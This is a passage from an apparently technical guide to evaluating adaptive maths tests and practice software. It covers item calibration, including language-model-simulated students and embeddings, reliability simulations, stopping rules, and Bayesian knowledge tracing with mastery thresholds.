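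Another option is the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination, so the selection rule can't favour items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. The model also needs fewer students. MAP Growth uses it, as does Behavioral Research and Teaching's *easyCBM® Test Development in Grades K-8* (2026) for most of its maths items. If the items do differ in discrimination, however, the reported standard errors will still be wrong, this time because the model ignores those differences.

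### Adding items to a live test

Once the test is running, the developer can add new items to it and leave them out of the score. If 5,000 students a term each answer two new items, that gives 10,000 answers, enough for 20 items at 500 answers each. NWEA also tries out its new items in live tests.

The new items should go to students of widely varying ability. It is tempting to let the adaptive rule place them, so that each goes to students who have an even chance of answering it. But in the two-parameter model, an answer provides this much information about an item's discrimination:

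(θ − b)²P(1 − P)

A student's response gives no information about an item's discrimination when the student's ability equals the item's difficulty. For an item with a = 1.2, the response gives the most information when the student's ability is about two standard deviations above or below the difficulty. The students who reveal most about difficulty are therefore nearly useless for estimating discrimination, as Martha Stocking showed in work cited by *Computerized adaptive testing* (2010). The narrow range of students in an adaptive test also lowers simple estimates of discrimination, according to *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026).

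The same happens if the developer treats students' ability estimates as exact. By a rough calculation, a standard error of 0.37 in those estimates makes an item with a true discrimination of 1.2 look like one of about 1.0. *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* (2024) accepts this inaccuracy because its design chooses which test-takers see each new item, so the usual alternative of assuming normally distributed ability would give biased results. But it notes that the inaccuracy grows as the scored test gets shorter. For a test of only 20 items, a method that accounts for error in the ability estimates is worth the extra work.

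### Substitutes for trying items on students

Trials are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate item statistics before any student answers the items. One is to have a language model answer in place of students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 fraction-subtraction items that 536 middle-school students had already answered. It used eight set-ups of models from the Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral families, and each simulated 536 students.

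When the prompt only asked for a typical student's answers, the simulated students were too similar to one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced five different patterns of right and wrong answers, compared with 267 among the real students, and 64% of its simulated students got everything right. The researchers then gave each simulated student a profile stating which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, the student had mastered. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning turned on, the rank correlation between simulated and real item difficulty rose from 0.24 to 0.86, and to 0.90 when the mix of profiles matched that of the real students.

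A model can rank items well by difficulty and still estimate their difficulties too poorly to be useful. The smallest typical error in difficulty was 0.73, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Mistral Small 3.2 never got below 3.3. With an error of 0.73, an item that the software predicts half the students will solve is actually solved by about 67% or 33% of them. The best results also relied on skill profiles estimated from the same 536 students whose answers the models were supposed to predict. The items have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. The study estimated only difficulty, so it doesn't help with discrimination, where errors cause the damage in adaptive selection.

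The method costs no more than about $14 per 100 simulated students, and Zhou and colleagues recommend it for narrowing a large pool to the items worth trying on real students. For the maths package, it could cut 600 draft items to 300 before any school sees them.

A second substitute uses text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Mehrabi (2026), in *When Can Text Embeddings Replace Item Calibration?*, studied a 50-item personality questionnaire covering five traits. When a test measures several traits, each item has a discrimination for each trait, called a loading. Mehrabi derived the loadings from the items' wording instead of people's answers, then simulated 20-item adaptive tests for 200 people.

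The embedding-based estimates correlated 0.825 with the true traits, compared with 0.857 for estimates using calibrated loadings. But the test's reported uncertainty was nearly four times as high, because questionnaire items about different traits use similar language and their embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction. A cruder version based on shared words understated its uncertainty, which matched the calibrated test's although its actual error was about a fifth larger. Mehrabi advises against using standard errors from embeddings for important decisions or stopping rules until people's answers are available. The simulation also still depended partly on calibration, because it took the average size of the loadings from the calibrated items. It doesn't show whether embeddings would work for maths, where "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" and "Solve 3x + 5 = 21" look almost identical but the second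 has a fractional answer.

Developers can also train a model on calibrated items to predict difficulty and discrimination from an item's features. Sharpnack and Lo (2026), in *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, did this for vocabulary items in Duolingo's practice test, using 3,326 that ask whether a word is real and 585 that ask for the missing letters of a word. The features included word length, how common the word is and how typical its spelling is. They trained a small neural network on four fifths of the items and measured how well it predicted answers to the remaining fifth.

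The network condensed the features into only six numbers per item, and larger designs did no better. Adding embeddings of the passage made predictions worse, because 585 items were too few to learn from so many numbers. A maths developer with 300 calibrated items would face the same limit. Maths items also have no simple equivalent of word frequency, though Zhou and colleagues cite work in which the number of solution steps and the likely misconceptions helped predict the difficulty of new maths items. The model also couldn't detect a wrong answer key from features of the text.

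### Duolingo's S2A3

Duolingo uses such predictions in a live test and counts new items towards scores from the start. Its S2A3 system ("Soft Scoring" and "Adaptive Adaptive Administration") combines calibration and testing. Sharpnack and colleagues, who describe the system, argue that separate trials take up test-takers' time, and that trying items in a public practice test exposes the items to cheats and to people who aren't trying hard.

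A new item enters the bank with a range of plausible values for a and b, predicted from its features. The range narrows as answers arrive. For each possible ability, soft scoring averages the probability of a correct answer over all the plausible values, which gives a flatter curve than a single value would.

Suppose an item has a = 1.2, and its difficulty is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The probability of a correct answer is then 0.71 for a student at θ = 1 and 0.29 for a student at θ = −1. If the difficulty were known to be 0, these probabilities would be 0.77 and 0.23. A correct answer to the uncertain item is therefore 2.4 times as likely from the stronger student as from the weaker one, instead of 3.3 times, so it moves the ability estimate less.

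Item selection also uses the range. The system randomly draws values of a and b for each item (Thompson sampling), then calculates how informative the item would be with those values, averaged over the test-taker's plausible abilities. It limits how often each item appears. The drawn values are nearly the same every time for an item with a narrow range, but when the range is wide, the system sometimes draws a high discrimination and gives the item to a test-taker whose ability suits it, and the answers help narrow the range. Items that turn out to discriminate poorly gradually drop out of use.

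Soft scoring also limits the damage from overestimated discrimination, because a lucky draw can get an item chosen but the score still uses the full range of values. Like any adaptive rule, however, the selection rule mostly sends items to people near their difficulty, whose answers provide little information about discrimination.

Sharpnack and colleagues simulated 100,000 sessions, each with 18 real-or-made-up words and 9 missing-word items, which together take at most four and a half minutes. The correlation between estimated and true ability ranged from 0.83 for scores based only on the real-or-made-up words to 0.90 for missing-word scores that also drew on the other answers. Reliability is the square of this correlation, so it ranged from about 0.69 to 0.81. That is reasonable for a few minutes of testing, but the highest value is still below the maths package's 0.86.

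The simulation assumes that its own model is correct. The researchers drew each item's "true" a and b from the same range of plausible values that the system used to choose and score items, and generated answers from the same formulas, so the system's uncertainty about a new item is exactly right by construction. With real items, the feature model might make a wrong estimate with high confidence for a word that is rare in print but familiar from video games, and the simulation can't show what would happen in that case.

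The comparison with single best values shows only that exploring new items has little effect on accuracy, since the two versions were equally accurate. Sharpnack and colleagues don't compare S2A3 with a conventional bank calibrated in a separate trial, and they don't report accuracy separately for people who got many new items.

### Should uncalibrated items count?

The case for counting new items toward a student's score is strongest when a test needs a constant supply of them. An unscored item takes a student's time without benefiting that student. Students who can tell that an item doesn't count may not try, and their answers then make it look harder than it is. Soft scoring also accounts for uncertainty better than most existing tests, which treat estimates from 200 students as exact.

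But soft scoring discounts an item only for uncertainty about its difficulty and discrimination, not for the chance that the item is broken. In the maths package, one correct answer marked wrong lowers a student's θ by about 0.17. With the uncertain item above, soft scoring would reduce the drop to about 0.12. The next few hundred answers would reveal the fault, but the students who gave them would already have their scores.

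The reasons for dropping separate trials are also weaker in a school. Organised cheating, such as selling leaked questions, is less likely on a fractions test for 11-year-olds than on a language test for university admission. Students have no reason to try less hard on unscored items if the software doesn't identify them, and adding two lengthens the test by only a tenth.

How soon a new item counts towards a score should therefore depend on how the score is used. When the practice software uses it to pick the next exercise, a new item can count immediately with reduced weight, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes. When the score sets a student's maths group, a new item should count only after people have reviewed it, several hundred students have answered it and it has passed the fit checks. If a school needs new items to count sooner, the vendor can calibrate them on the start-of-term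 test, which a whole year group sits. The software can use a provisional score to choose the first exercises, and the vendor can then calibrate the new items on everyone's answers, remove the broken ones and rescore the test before the school sets its groups.

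## Checking the reliability of ability estimates

Developers can't observe a student's true ability directly, so they usually check ability estimates with a simulation. Software generates students with known abilities, gives them the adaptive test, and measures how close the estimates come to those abilities. Simulation is cheap and can be done before any child takes the test, but it assumes that real students answer as the item response theory (IRT) model predicts, which can only be tested with real answers.

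### Running the simulation

The developer starts by drawing a true ability for each simulated student. Drawing abilities from a bell curve that resembles the real population's shows how the test would perform in a typical year group, but only about 19 of 3,000 students would have an ability below −2.5. Spreading abilities evenly puts enough students at the extremes to check the estimates there. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated 100 test-takers at each of 36 ability levels from −3.5 to 3.5. The developer of the maths package should run the simulation both ways.

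For each item, the software then calculates the probability that the simulated student answers correctly, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and marks the answer right if the number is no higher than the probability. A student at θ = 1 has a 0.77 probability of answering "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" correctly, so a draw of 0.42 gives a right answer and a draw of 0.81 gives a wrong one.

The simulated students should take the test through the same code that real students will use, including the rules on topics and the limits on how often an item appears. A separate research program that can pick any item in the bank will usually make the ability estimates look more precise than the product's. It will also miss bugs in the product, such as a filter that hides every typed-answer item.

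After the simulation, the developer compares the estimates with the true abilities at each ability level. Bias, the average of the estimate minus the truth, shows whether scores run too high or too low. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical size of the error in either direction. Coverage is how often the test's stated interval contains the true ability. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate should miss the true ability about 5% of the time, so a miss rate of 15% means the stated standard errors are too small. With 1,000 simulated students at each level, chance moves the miss rate by about 0.7 percentage points and the bias by about 0.01.

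Smarter Balanced's *Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement* gives results for adaptive English and maths tests that several US states share. Before the 2023–24 tests, a contractor simulated 3,000 students for each of grades 3 to 8 on the standard version, and fewer for the braille and Spanish versions. The 95% intervals failed to include the true ability of between 3.5% and 5.6% of the simulated students, and the average bias in maths never exceeded 0.06. The bias came from students far below the lowest cutoff score, whose abilities the test underestimated, and was negligible near the cutoffs. Smarter Balanced subtracts the estimate from the truth, so a positive bias in its tables means that scores are too low. A reviewer comparing two vendors should check whether both subtract in the same order.

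A simulation can also have pass marks. NWEA's *MAP Growth Technical Report for 2024–2025* (2026) lists some of the 14 or more criteria that each test must meet before release. For example, the RMSE must be at most 4 points and the correlation between true and estimated scores at least 0.95. If a test fails, NWEA adds items or redesigns it. Seventh graders' maths scores have a standard deviation of about 20.5 points, so 4 points is about 0.2 on the maths package's scale. The package, with an error of 0.37 and a correlation of 0.94, would fail both criteria. It has only 20 items, while MAP Growth reading tests have about 40.

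### Precision at each ability level

The package's standard error of 0.37 and reliability of 0.86 apply only if all 20 items suit the student. If the bank has plenty of items for average and strong students but none easier than b = −1, weaker students get 20 items that are all too hard.

| True ability | Typical number right out of 20 | Standard error | Reliability (1 − SE²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or above | 10 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
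| −1.5 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| −2 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| −2.5 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| −3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Leaving easy items out of the bank lowers the reliability for the whole population only from 0.861 to 0.856, because only 16% of students have an ability below −1 and most of them are only a little below it. A vendor could truthfully report 0.86 for either bank. But without the easy items, a student at −2.5 gets about 17 of the 20 questions wrong and has a 5% chance of getting all of them wrong.

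The same thing happens in large state tests. Smarter Balanced's grade 7 maths test had a reliability of 0.944 among about 182,000 students in 2023–24, but the average standard error was 43.6 points for the lowest-scoring tenth of students and 17.9 for the second-highest tenth. Smarter Balanced attributes this pattern to a question bank that is hard relative to its students' ability. The selection software can run out of easier questions that still meet the test's content rules.

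Reliability for English learners on that test was 0.815. Their scores vary less than those of all students, which alone would reduce reliability to about 0.89 even if the test measured them equally well. The rest of the drop comes from larger measurement errors. A school that sees only the 0.815 can't tell how much of the problem easier items would fix, so it should also ask for the standard errors.

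MAP Growth avoids most of this problem. In autumn 2024, its average standard error in grade 7 maths was 3.34 points for the lowest tenth of students and 3.24 for a middle tenth. The software can give students items from lower grades, and the weakest seventh graders got mostly those. This suits a test meant to find a student's level, but a test of whether students have learned this year's curriculum can't use as many lower-grade items, because getting a grade 4 item right is weak evidence of grade 7 skills. The maths package uses its score to set the starting point for practice, so its item bank should include primary-school items.

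### From errors to wrong placements

Schools need to know how often errors lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a student's true ability is 0.3 above the cutoff for the harder maths course. With a standard error of 0.37, the estimate falls below the cutoff about 21% of the time. Reducing that risk to 10% would require a standard error of 0.23, which takes about 51 well-matched items. That is a long test for an 11-year-old, which is another reason to have a teacher review students near the cutoff.

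Smarter Balanced sorts students into four achievement levels and estimates how often it chooses the right one. Analysts draw a bell curve centred on each student's score, with the standard error as its standard deviation, and calculate how much of the curve lies in each level. One grade 11 maths student scored 2606, which is in level 2, with a standard error of 31. The curve gives a 74% chance that the student belongs in level 2, a 24% chance of level 3 and a 2% chance of level 1. Across all grade 7 maths students, the test chose the right level an estimated 85.6% of the time, so about 26,000 students were placed in the wrong one. If the test's standard errors are too small, for instance because of calibration error, the real number of misplaced students is higher.

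Accuracy is the chance that a student is in the right group, and consistency is the chance that a second test would put the student in the same group. Lee, Harris and colleagues (2026) work through examples of both. For the maths package with a cutoff at θ = 0, about 11% of students are in the wrong course, but about 16% would change course if they took the test again. The second figure is larger because either test can be wrong. Schools can observe only the second figure, and parents may think every change is a mistake by the software.

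### The pull towards the average

Unlike maximum likelihood, a Bayesian method pulls every estimate towards the average, because it starts from the spread of ability in the population. On the maths package's scale, this starting information is equivalent to one unit of item information, and the 20 items provide 7.2 units. A student whose true ability is 1 therefore gets an estimate of about 0.88 on average.

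Bayesian estimates are slightly closer to the truth overall, with a typical error of 0.35 instead of 0.37, but worse for students with unusually high or low ability. With the bank that has no items below −1, the student at −2.5 would typically get an estimate of about −2.0, which is half a standard deviation too high. The stated standard error would be only about 0.40, because the calculation includes the assumption about the population as evidence. A report that gives only standard errors would therefore make this student look better measured under the Bayesian method, despite the error in the estimate.

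The method can also change how many students a school selects. If a school puts everyone above θ = 1 in a top set, about 32 students in a year group of 200 should qualify based on their true ability. The school would select about 35 using maximum likelihood, because random error spreads the estimates out, and about 29 using the Bayesian method. With a cutoff at the population average, the choice of method makes almost no difference to the number selected.

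MAP Growth uses Bayesian estimates to choose items during the test, starting from the student's previous score if there is one. It then calculates the final score by maximum likelihood, so the previous score affects which questions the student sees but isn't part of the final score. To get a finite score when the answers are all right or all wrong, the software adds two imaginary answers, a correct one to an extremely easy item and a wrong one to an extremely hard item. This design is also reasonable for the maths package, because a teacher can tell parents that the score depends only on the student's own answers this term.

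### Stopping rules

Ending each test at a target standard error, rather than after 20 items as the maths package does, gives students similarly precise scores but makes some tests much longer. With a target of 0.37 and the bank that has no items below −1, the student at −2.5 would need about 41 items and would get about 35 of them wrong. The weakest students would therefore sit the longest and most discouraging tests. Adding 20 well-matched easy items to the bank would bring this student's test back down to 20 items.

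Choosing questions adaptively can make a test much shorter. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, which used a bank of 2,815 medical exam questions, the software needed an average of 58 questions to reach a standard error of 0.316 in its ability estimates when it chose the most informative questions, and 89 when it chose at random.

A test that stops at a stated standard error may be less accurate than that figure suggests. In one simulation study, tests stopped at a stated standard error of 0.5, but the actual RMSE was 0.72. The gap probably arose because the study used Bayesian estimates and simulated abilities from −3.5 to 3.5, while item difficulties ranged only from −1.11 to 1.44. The correlation between true and estimated ability was still 0.96, because even large errors barely change the ranking of people whose abilities are so far apart. A vendor that reports only a correlation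 could hide errors of this size.

Many school tests combine length and precision rules for stopping. MAP Growth ends once the student has answered a minimum number of items and the standard error is acceptable, or once the test reaches its maximum length.

If the score only decides between two courses, the test can instead stop when the 95% interval no longer includes the cutoff. A student 1.5 above the cutoff could finish after about 5 well-matched items, but a student 0.3 above it would need about 119. The test therefore needs a maximum length, and a teacher should decide about the students who reach it. It also needs a minimum length, because 5 items can't cover the maths that 11- to 14-year-olds study. The developer should simulate this rule to find how often it actually misplaces students, because the software checks the interval after every answer, and each check is another chance for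 a lucky run to end the test.

### What the simulation leaves out

A simulation can contain the same mistakes as the product. If a programming error drops the guessing allowance, c, from the probability formula, and the simulation generates answers with the same formula, the simulated students never guess and the results don't reveal the error. A real student who guesses right a quarter of the time would get about half the questions right on multiple-choice items 0.6 above the student's ability, so the test would overestimate that ability by about 0.6. A different programmer should therefore write the code that generates the answers. The simulation should also use slightly different item parameters from the product's, to allow for calibration error.

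The model also gives each simulated student a single maths ability, but a real student may be good at geometry and weak at algebra. The real student's score then depends on which topics the test chooses, and the standard error doesn't account for this.

Real students can also stop trying. A student who wants to go to lunch might type anything into six of the 20 answer boxes. This loses about three correct answers and lowers θ by about 0.5, but the stated standard error hardly changes. Software can detect such rapid guessing from the time each answer takes. The developer sets a time limit for each item, too short for anyone to have read the question, and then checks how often answers given within that limit are correct. With a three-second limit on a four-option item, about 25% correct means students are guessing, while 80% correct means the question is easy and the limit is too high.

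MAP Growth alerts the adult in the room when it detects rapid guessing, so they can encourage the student to try. This is better than correcting the score later. Leaving out the six guesses would remove most of the error in θ, but the remaining 14 answers would give a standard error of about 0.45. Students may also guess more on questions that look hard, in which case leaving out the guesses would make the score too high. A student with many rapid guesses should take the test again.

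Finally, the model assumes that ability stays the same during the test. A student who hasn't added fractions since June may remember how at question 8, and another may get tired at question 15. To check for this, the developer can compare real students' results with the model's predictions separately for the first and last ten questions. Raw success rates wouldn't show this reliably, because the software changes the difficulty during the test. If students do worse than predicted early on and better later, a few unscored warm-up questions may help.

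The developer can add guessing, tiredness or learning to the simulation to see how much each would change the scores, but needs data from real students to find out how common these behaviours are.

### Predicting answers that the system has not seen

Machine-learning researchers often use a different check, which relies on real answers. In the usual procedure, as Zhuang and colleagues describe it, researchers use perhaps 70% of the students to calibrate the items and train the selection rule, 20% to adjust the system and 10% for the final test. For each student in the final test, the system predicts answers that the researchers held back, as in the training of a selection rule. The researchers usually report accuracy, which is the share of right predictions, or AUC, which is the chance that the system gives a higher probability of a right answer to a question the student got right than to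 one the student got wrong.

Because this method uses real answers, it can expose a bad model when a simulation can't. For example, if students strong in geometry are often weak in algebra, a single ability estimate will make poor predictions.

But predictions are not a sensitive measure of errors in ability. Suppose a student's true ability is 0.5 and the system estimates it as 1.0. On "Solve 3x + 5 = 20", the student's true probability of success is 0.65 and the system predicts 0.77. Either way, the best guess is that the student will answer correctly, so the error doesn't change accuracy on this item. Cross-entropy, which uses the probabilities themselves, would get worse by only about 6%. Yet an ability error of 0.5 is enough to put many students in the wrong course.

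An ability estimate can also be wrong and still predict a student's answers well. A student who guesses throughout gets a low estimate whatever their ability, and that estimate predicts the rest of the guesses very well. A simulation at least compares the estimate with a known true ability.

Another problem is that the system can only choose questions that the student has already answered. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCAT*, argue that this turns an adaptive test into an exercise in predicting answers from a fixed history. In one of their datasets, from an online maths platform, about 18,000 students gave 5.5 million answers to 7,652 questions, or about 300 answers each, which is 4% of the bank. If the old software never gave weak students easy questions, nobody can tell from the data whether a new rule that gives them easy questions would measure them better.

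AgentCAT fills the gap with language models that simulate the students. If a student's real answer exists, the system mostly uses it to correct the simulated answer; otherwise it accepts the simulated one. This lets researchers try any selection rule. But the "true" abilities in the AgentCAT experiments are IRT estimates from the students' complete records, so comparing against them can't show whether the IRT model is wrong. The answers to unseen questions also depend on how closely a language model resembles a child, and the fraction-subtraction study in the previous section found that simulated students can be far too similar to one another. AgentCAT is more useful for finding faults in a selection rule than for showing that a test is reliable.

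A better compromise is to ask a few hundred real students to answer 60 items over several lessons. The developer can then run the 20-item adaptive test on their recorded answers and compare its estimate with one from the 40 items it didn't use. Comparing it with an estimate from all 60 would make the agreement look too good, because the same 20 answers would contribute to both estimates. Language models can answer far more items than children can. Zheng and colleagues had 38 models answer all 2,815 questions, and adaptive tests averaging 37 items gave nearly the same estimates, with a correlation of 0.988. That supports the arithmetic of adaptive testing, but it doesn't show how boredom or impatience would affect students' estimates.

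### Checks on real students

Once real students have taken the test, the developer can check whether their answers fit the model. Zheng and colleagues did this for their medical question bank, using data from the students on whom it was calibrated. The strongest common pattern in the answers accounted for about 7.5 times as much variation as the next strongest, which supports using a single ability score. After allowing for ability, they found no pair of questions whose answers had a correlation above 0.20. Related questions, such as two about the same diagram, give less information than the formula assumes.

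NWEA calculates outfit, the measure of surprising answers from the calibration stage, for each item and each student, and accepts values between 0.5 and 1.5. In 2024–25, 94% of its maths items stayed in that range all year. However, outfit is a weak check in an adaptive test. When a student has exactly an even chance of answering correctly, the formula gives 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so a student who guesses on well-matched items can get a nearly perfect outfit value. For the maths package, time per answer is a better way to find students who aren't trying.

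Repeat testing measures how much a student's score changes from one day to another, which a model can't calculate. Students take the test twice, a week or two apart, with different items and no maths teaching on the tested topics in between. If the package's standard error of 0.37 is correct, the two sets of scores should correlate at about 0.88 in a typical year group. A correlation of 0.75 would mean the real standard error is about 0.58. With 200 students, the measured correlation would rarely fall below 0.84 if the true value were 0.88, so a school or a small group of schools could run this check.

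Like reliability, the correlation will be lower in a selective school, so the developer should also check how much individual students' scores change. Whatever the mix of students, the standard deviation of the changes should be about 0.53 (0.37 times the square root of 2).

In grade 7 maths, the reliability of MAP Growth calculated from its standard errors was 0.97. Among about 707,000 students, the correlation between scores in different terms was lower, at 0.90 from autumn to winter and 0.88 from autumn to spring. Some students learned more than others in the months between tests, so these lower figures reflect real change as well as error. Reliability over a week or two is probably somewhere between these correlations and 0.97. Lee and Harris's *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2025) covers generalizability theory, which can separate sources of error such as the choice of questions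 and the day of the test, if the developer collects the right data.

A vendor can also raise these figures by combining year groups. When NWEA calculated reliability for all girls or all boys across every grade, it got 0.99 in maths, because scores vary much more between the ages of 5 and 18 than within one grade. The autumn-to-winter correlation for girls was 0.96. NWEA explains the effect, but a less careful vendor might not. A school that wants to sort 12-year-olds needs the figure for 12-year-olds.

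Repeat testing doesn't catch an error that happens both times. If the software marks every unsimplified fraction wrong, a student who doesn't simplify will get a low score twice, and the two scores will agree. Schools can find such errors by comparing the package's scores with scores from an established test that a different organisation wrote and marked. Many schools already have state or national test scores, so this may cost nothing.

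Even if both tests measure the same ability, random error will keep the correlation between their scores below 1. With a reliability of 0.88 for the package and 0.94 for the other test, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.91. If the observed correlation is 0.70, random error alone can't explain the gap, and the correlation between the underlying abilities is about 0.77. The tests may cover different topics, or one may require more reading. The developer should then look at the students whose two scores differ most, read their answers, and ask their teachers which score looks right.

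## Checking when practice software decides a skill is mastered

Practice software decides whether each student has learned each skill in the course, and teachers see few of these decisions. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the software decides, how often it is wrong, and whether it tends to declare mastery too early or too late.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The best-known method is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s. It assumes that a student either has or hasn't learned a skill, and it tracks the probability, L, that the student has. For each skill, the developer estimates four parameters from past students' answers:

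- the starting probability, which is the value of L before any practice;
- slip (S), the chance that a student who has learned the skill answers wrongly;
- guess (G), the chance that a student who hasn't learned it answers correctly;
- learning (T), the chance that a student who hasn't learned it does so between one question and the next.

After each answer, the software updates L with Bayes' rule.

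After a correct answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / (L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G)

After a wrong answer: L′ = LS / (LS + (1 − L)(1 − G))

It then allows for learning:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose the maths package uses a starting probability of 0.4 for adding fractions, with slip 0.1, guess 0.2 and learning 0.15. A student gets the first question right. The first formula gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the learning step raises this to 0.79. A second correct answer raises it to 0.943, and the learning step then raises it to 0.952. The usual threshold is 0.95, so the software moves the student on after two questions.

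Now suppose the true guess rate is 0.35, which could easily happen with four-option questions if one option is so implausible that nobody picks it.

| Answers so far | L if guess is 0.2 | L if guess is 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One correct | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Two correct | 0.952 | 0.87 |
| Three correct | 0.99 | 0.954 |

With the same two correct answers, the probability that the student has learned the skill is now only 0.87, so the software should have asked a third question. In a year group of 200, about 83 students would get the first two questions right. The software's estimate implies that about 4 of them would not have learned the skill, but the real number would be about 11.

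Answers copied from the chat tutor have the same effect as lucky guesses. The package should count only the first attempt at each question, as most versions of BKT do, and should ignore any answer a student gives after the tutor has shown the solution.

### Errors in the parameters

In *Degree of Error in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Estimates*, Slater and Baker simulated student answers from known parameters and checked how well BKT recovered those parameters. With 25 students answering three questions each, 42% of the fits had a guess rate of zero. This is dangerous because the model then treats a single correct answer as proof of mastery. They recommend at least 250 students and six questions per skill to avoid such extremes, but even then 11% of their fits had a guess rate of zero. A reviewer should ask for the fitted parameters of every skill and look for guess rates near zero on multiple-choice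 questions.

Developers often limit the guess and slip rates to keep them sensible. One developer's limit of 0.3 would prevent BKT from fitting a true guess rate of 0.35. If a fitted value is exactly at its limit, the true value may lie beyond it.

Correct parameters don't remove the error either. In a second simulation, Slater and Baker used the true values and still found that the gap between real and declared mastery had a standard deviation of 1.4 questions, after subtracting the unavoidable delay while the software collects enough correct answers. BKT also ignores differences between real students, giving everyone the same learning rate. Earlier simulations that Slater and Baker cite found that mixing different kinds of students increased both premature and delayed mastery decisions.

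Asking more questions makes decisions about mastery more accurate, up to a point. *pyBKT* (2021), which describes a software library for BKT, simulated the hardest case, in which about half the students have learned the skill by the end. The accuracy of decisions at the 0.95 threshold levelled off at about 15 answers per skill. Many researchers think that more than 10 questions on one skill is too much for a student, so the practice software could ask some of the 15 in later weeks.

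### Estimating how often the software is wrong

If the software decides too early that a student has mastered a skill, the student gets later questions on it wrong. A late decision is harder to spot in the data because the student's extra correct answers look like successful practice.

To estimate the early errors, the developer can keep asking students about a skill after the software has moved them on. Typed answers are best, because students can rarely guess them. If S and G are the slip and guess rates of these check questions, then

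share who have learned the skill = (share of correct answers − G) / (1 − S − G)

Suppose typed questions have a guess rate of 0.05 and a slip rate of 0.10, and the students whom the software moved on get 79% right. The formula then estimates that 0.74/0.85, or 87%, of these students had learned the skill, so the software moved 13% on too early. If 95% had learned it, as the software estimated, they would get 86% right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 79% and 86%, the developer needs about 185 students per skill, or about 400 if the check uses the same easily guessed questions as the practice. The result also depends on the slip rate. If it is 0.15 instead of 0.10, the same 79% means that 93% of the students had learned the skill.

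To estimate late errors, the developer can give the same check questions to a random sample of students whom the software is still holding back. If they get 30% right, about 29% of them already know the skill. If teachers chose the sample, they would tend to pick students who look ready, and the estimate would be too high.

A delayed test also shows whether students remember the skill. The claims table requires 85% of students to get four out of five new questions right two weeks later. If the software's 95% were true and nobody forgot the skill, about 87% would pass, because even students who know the skill sometimes slip. With the true guess rate of 0.35, about 81% would pass if the new questions were as easy to guess as the practice ones. The 85% requirement falls between these two figures, so the test could catch the fault.

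But students do forget. ALEKS, McGraw Hill's practice system for American schools and colleges, asks each student a randomly chosen question on a topic they have already mastered, and the answer doesn't affect their result. Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues found in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* that students got about 60% of these questions right after several weeks. Even if every student had a 70% chance on each question, only about half would get at least four out of five right. The 85% pass mark is therefore probably too high unless the package also schedules revision. The developer should check this in a small pilot and reset the mark if necessary before the main test. Asking some questions on the day of the mastery decision and others two weeks later would show whether students forgot the skill or the software decided too early that they had mastered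 it.

Testing students on topics they haven't practised also helps. *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026) is a plan for an experiment in American middle schools that would randomly assign students to practise one of two sets of topics and test everyone on both a week later. Researchers could then compare each student's scores on practised and unpractised topics.

Teachers can check the cases that the numbers leave unclear. A maths teacher might ask 30 students whom the software has just moved on, and 30 whom it hasn't, to explain how they add two fractions. The teacher shouldn't know which group a student is in, because the software's estimate can sway the judgement. In *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025), 12 university teachers decided when simulated students had practised enough.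 Teachers who saw a graph of estimates from Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) stopped practice too early in 16% of runs, compared with 3% for a different model shown without a graph. BKT's graph tended to overestimate students' skill, and the teachers may have trusted it too much.

### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 would require one more correct answer from the student in the worked example. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues argue in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* that this is worthwhile. They studied 543 students using Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, in seven African countries. Students who finished a lesson with a mastery estimate of at least 0.98 got 83% of the next lesson's questions right, compared with 69% for those between 0.95 and 0.98. Allowing for differences between students reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4. Zhang and colleagues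 acknowledge that stronger students may also account for some of the remaining gap.

ALEKS compared a strict and a lenient mastery rule in a randomised experiment. It uses a points score rather than BKT. A correct answer earns one point, or two if it follows another correct answer, and a wrong answer usually subtracts one. The strict rule requires five points, which takes at least three correct answers, and the lenient rule requires three points, which takes at least two. From April 2023 to November 2024, the system randomly assigned each rule to 5% of the topics that students started. Matayoshi and colleagues then analysed 1.4 million later answers.

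The strict rule took students about two more steps per topic (7.4 instead of 5.4), where a step is an answer or a view of a worked solution. Several weeks later, it had raised the share of correct answers by less than two percentage points. Students whose first answer was wrong gained more, up to about four points, but this advantage also shrank with time. Part of the gain may have arisen because weaker students never reached the strict threshold, which would make the extra practice look more useful than it was. The researchers work for McGraw Hill, but the experiment is much stronger evidence than the Rori comparison. For the maths package, it supports keeping the threshold at 0.95 and asking for extra correct answers only from students who start badly.

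### Deep knowledge tracing

In 2015, Piech and colleagues replaced BKT's four parameters with a neural network, a method called deep knowledge tracing (DKT). The network keeps a list of numbers for each student. After each answer, it updates the list based on the question and whether the student was right, then uses the list to estimate the student's probability of success on each possible next question. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities better match the answers past students gave. Newer models use attention, which lets the network draw directly on any earlier answer.

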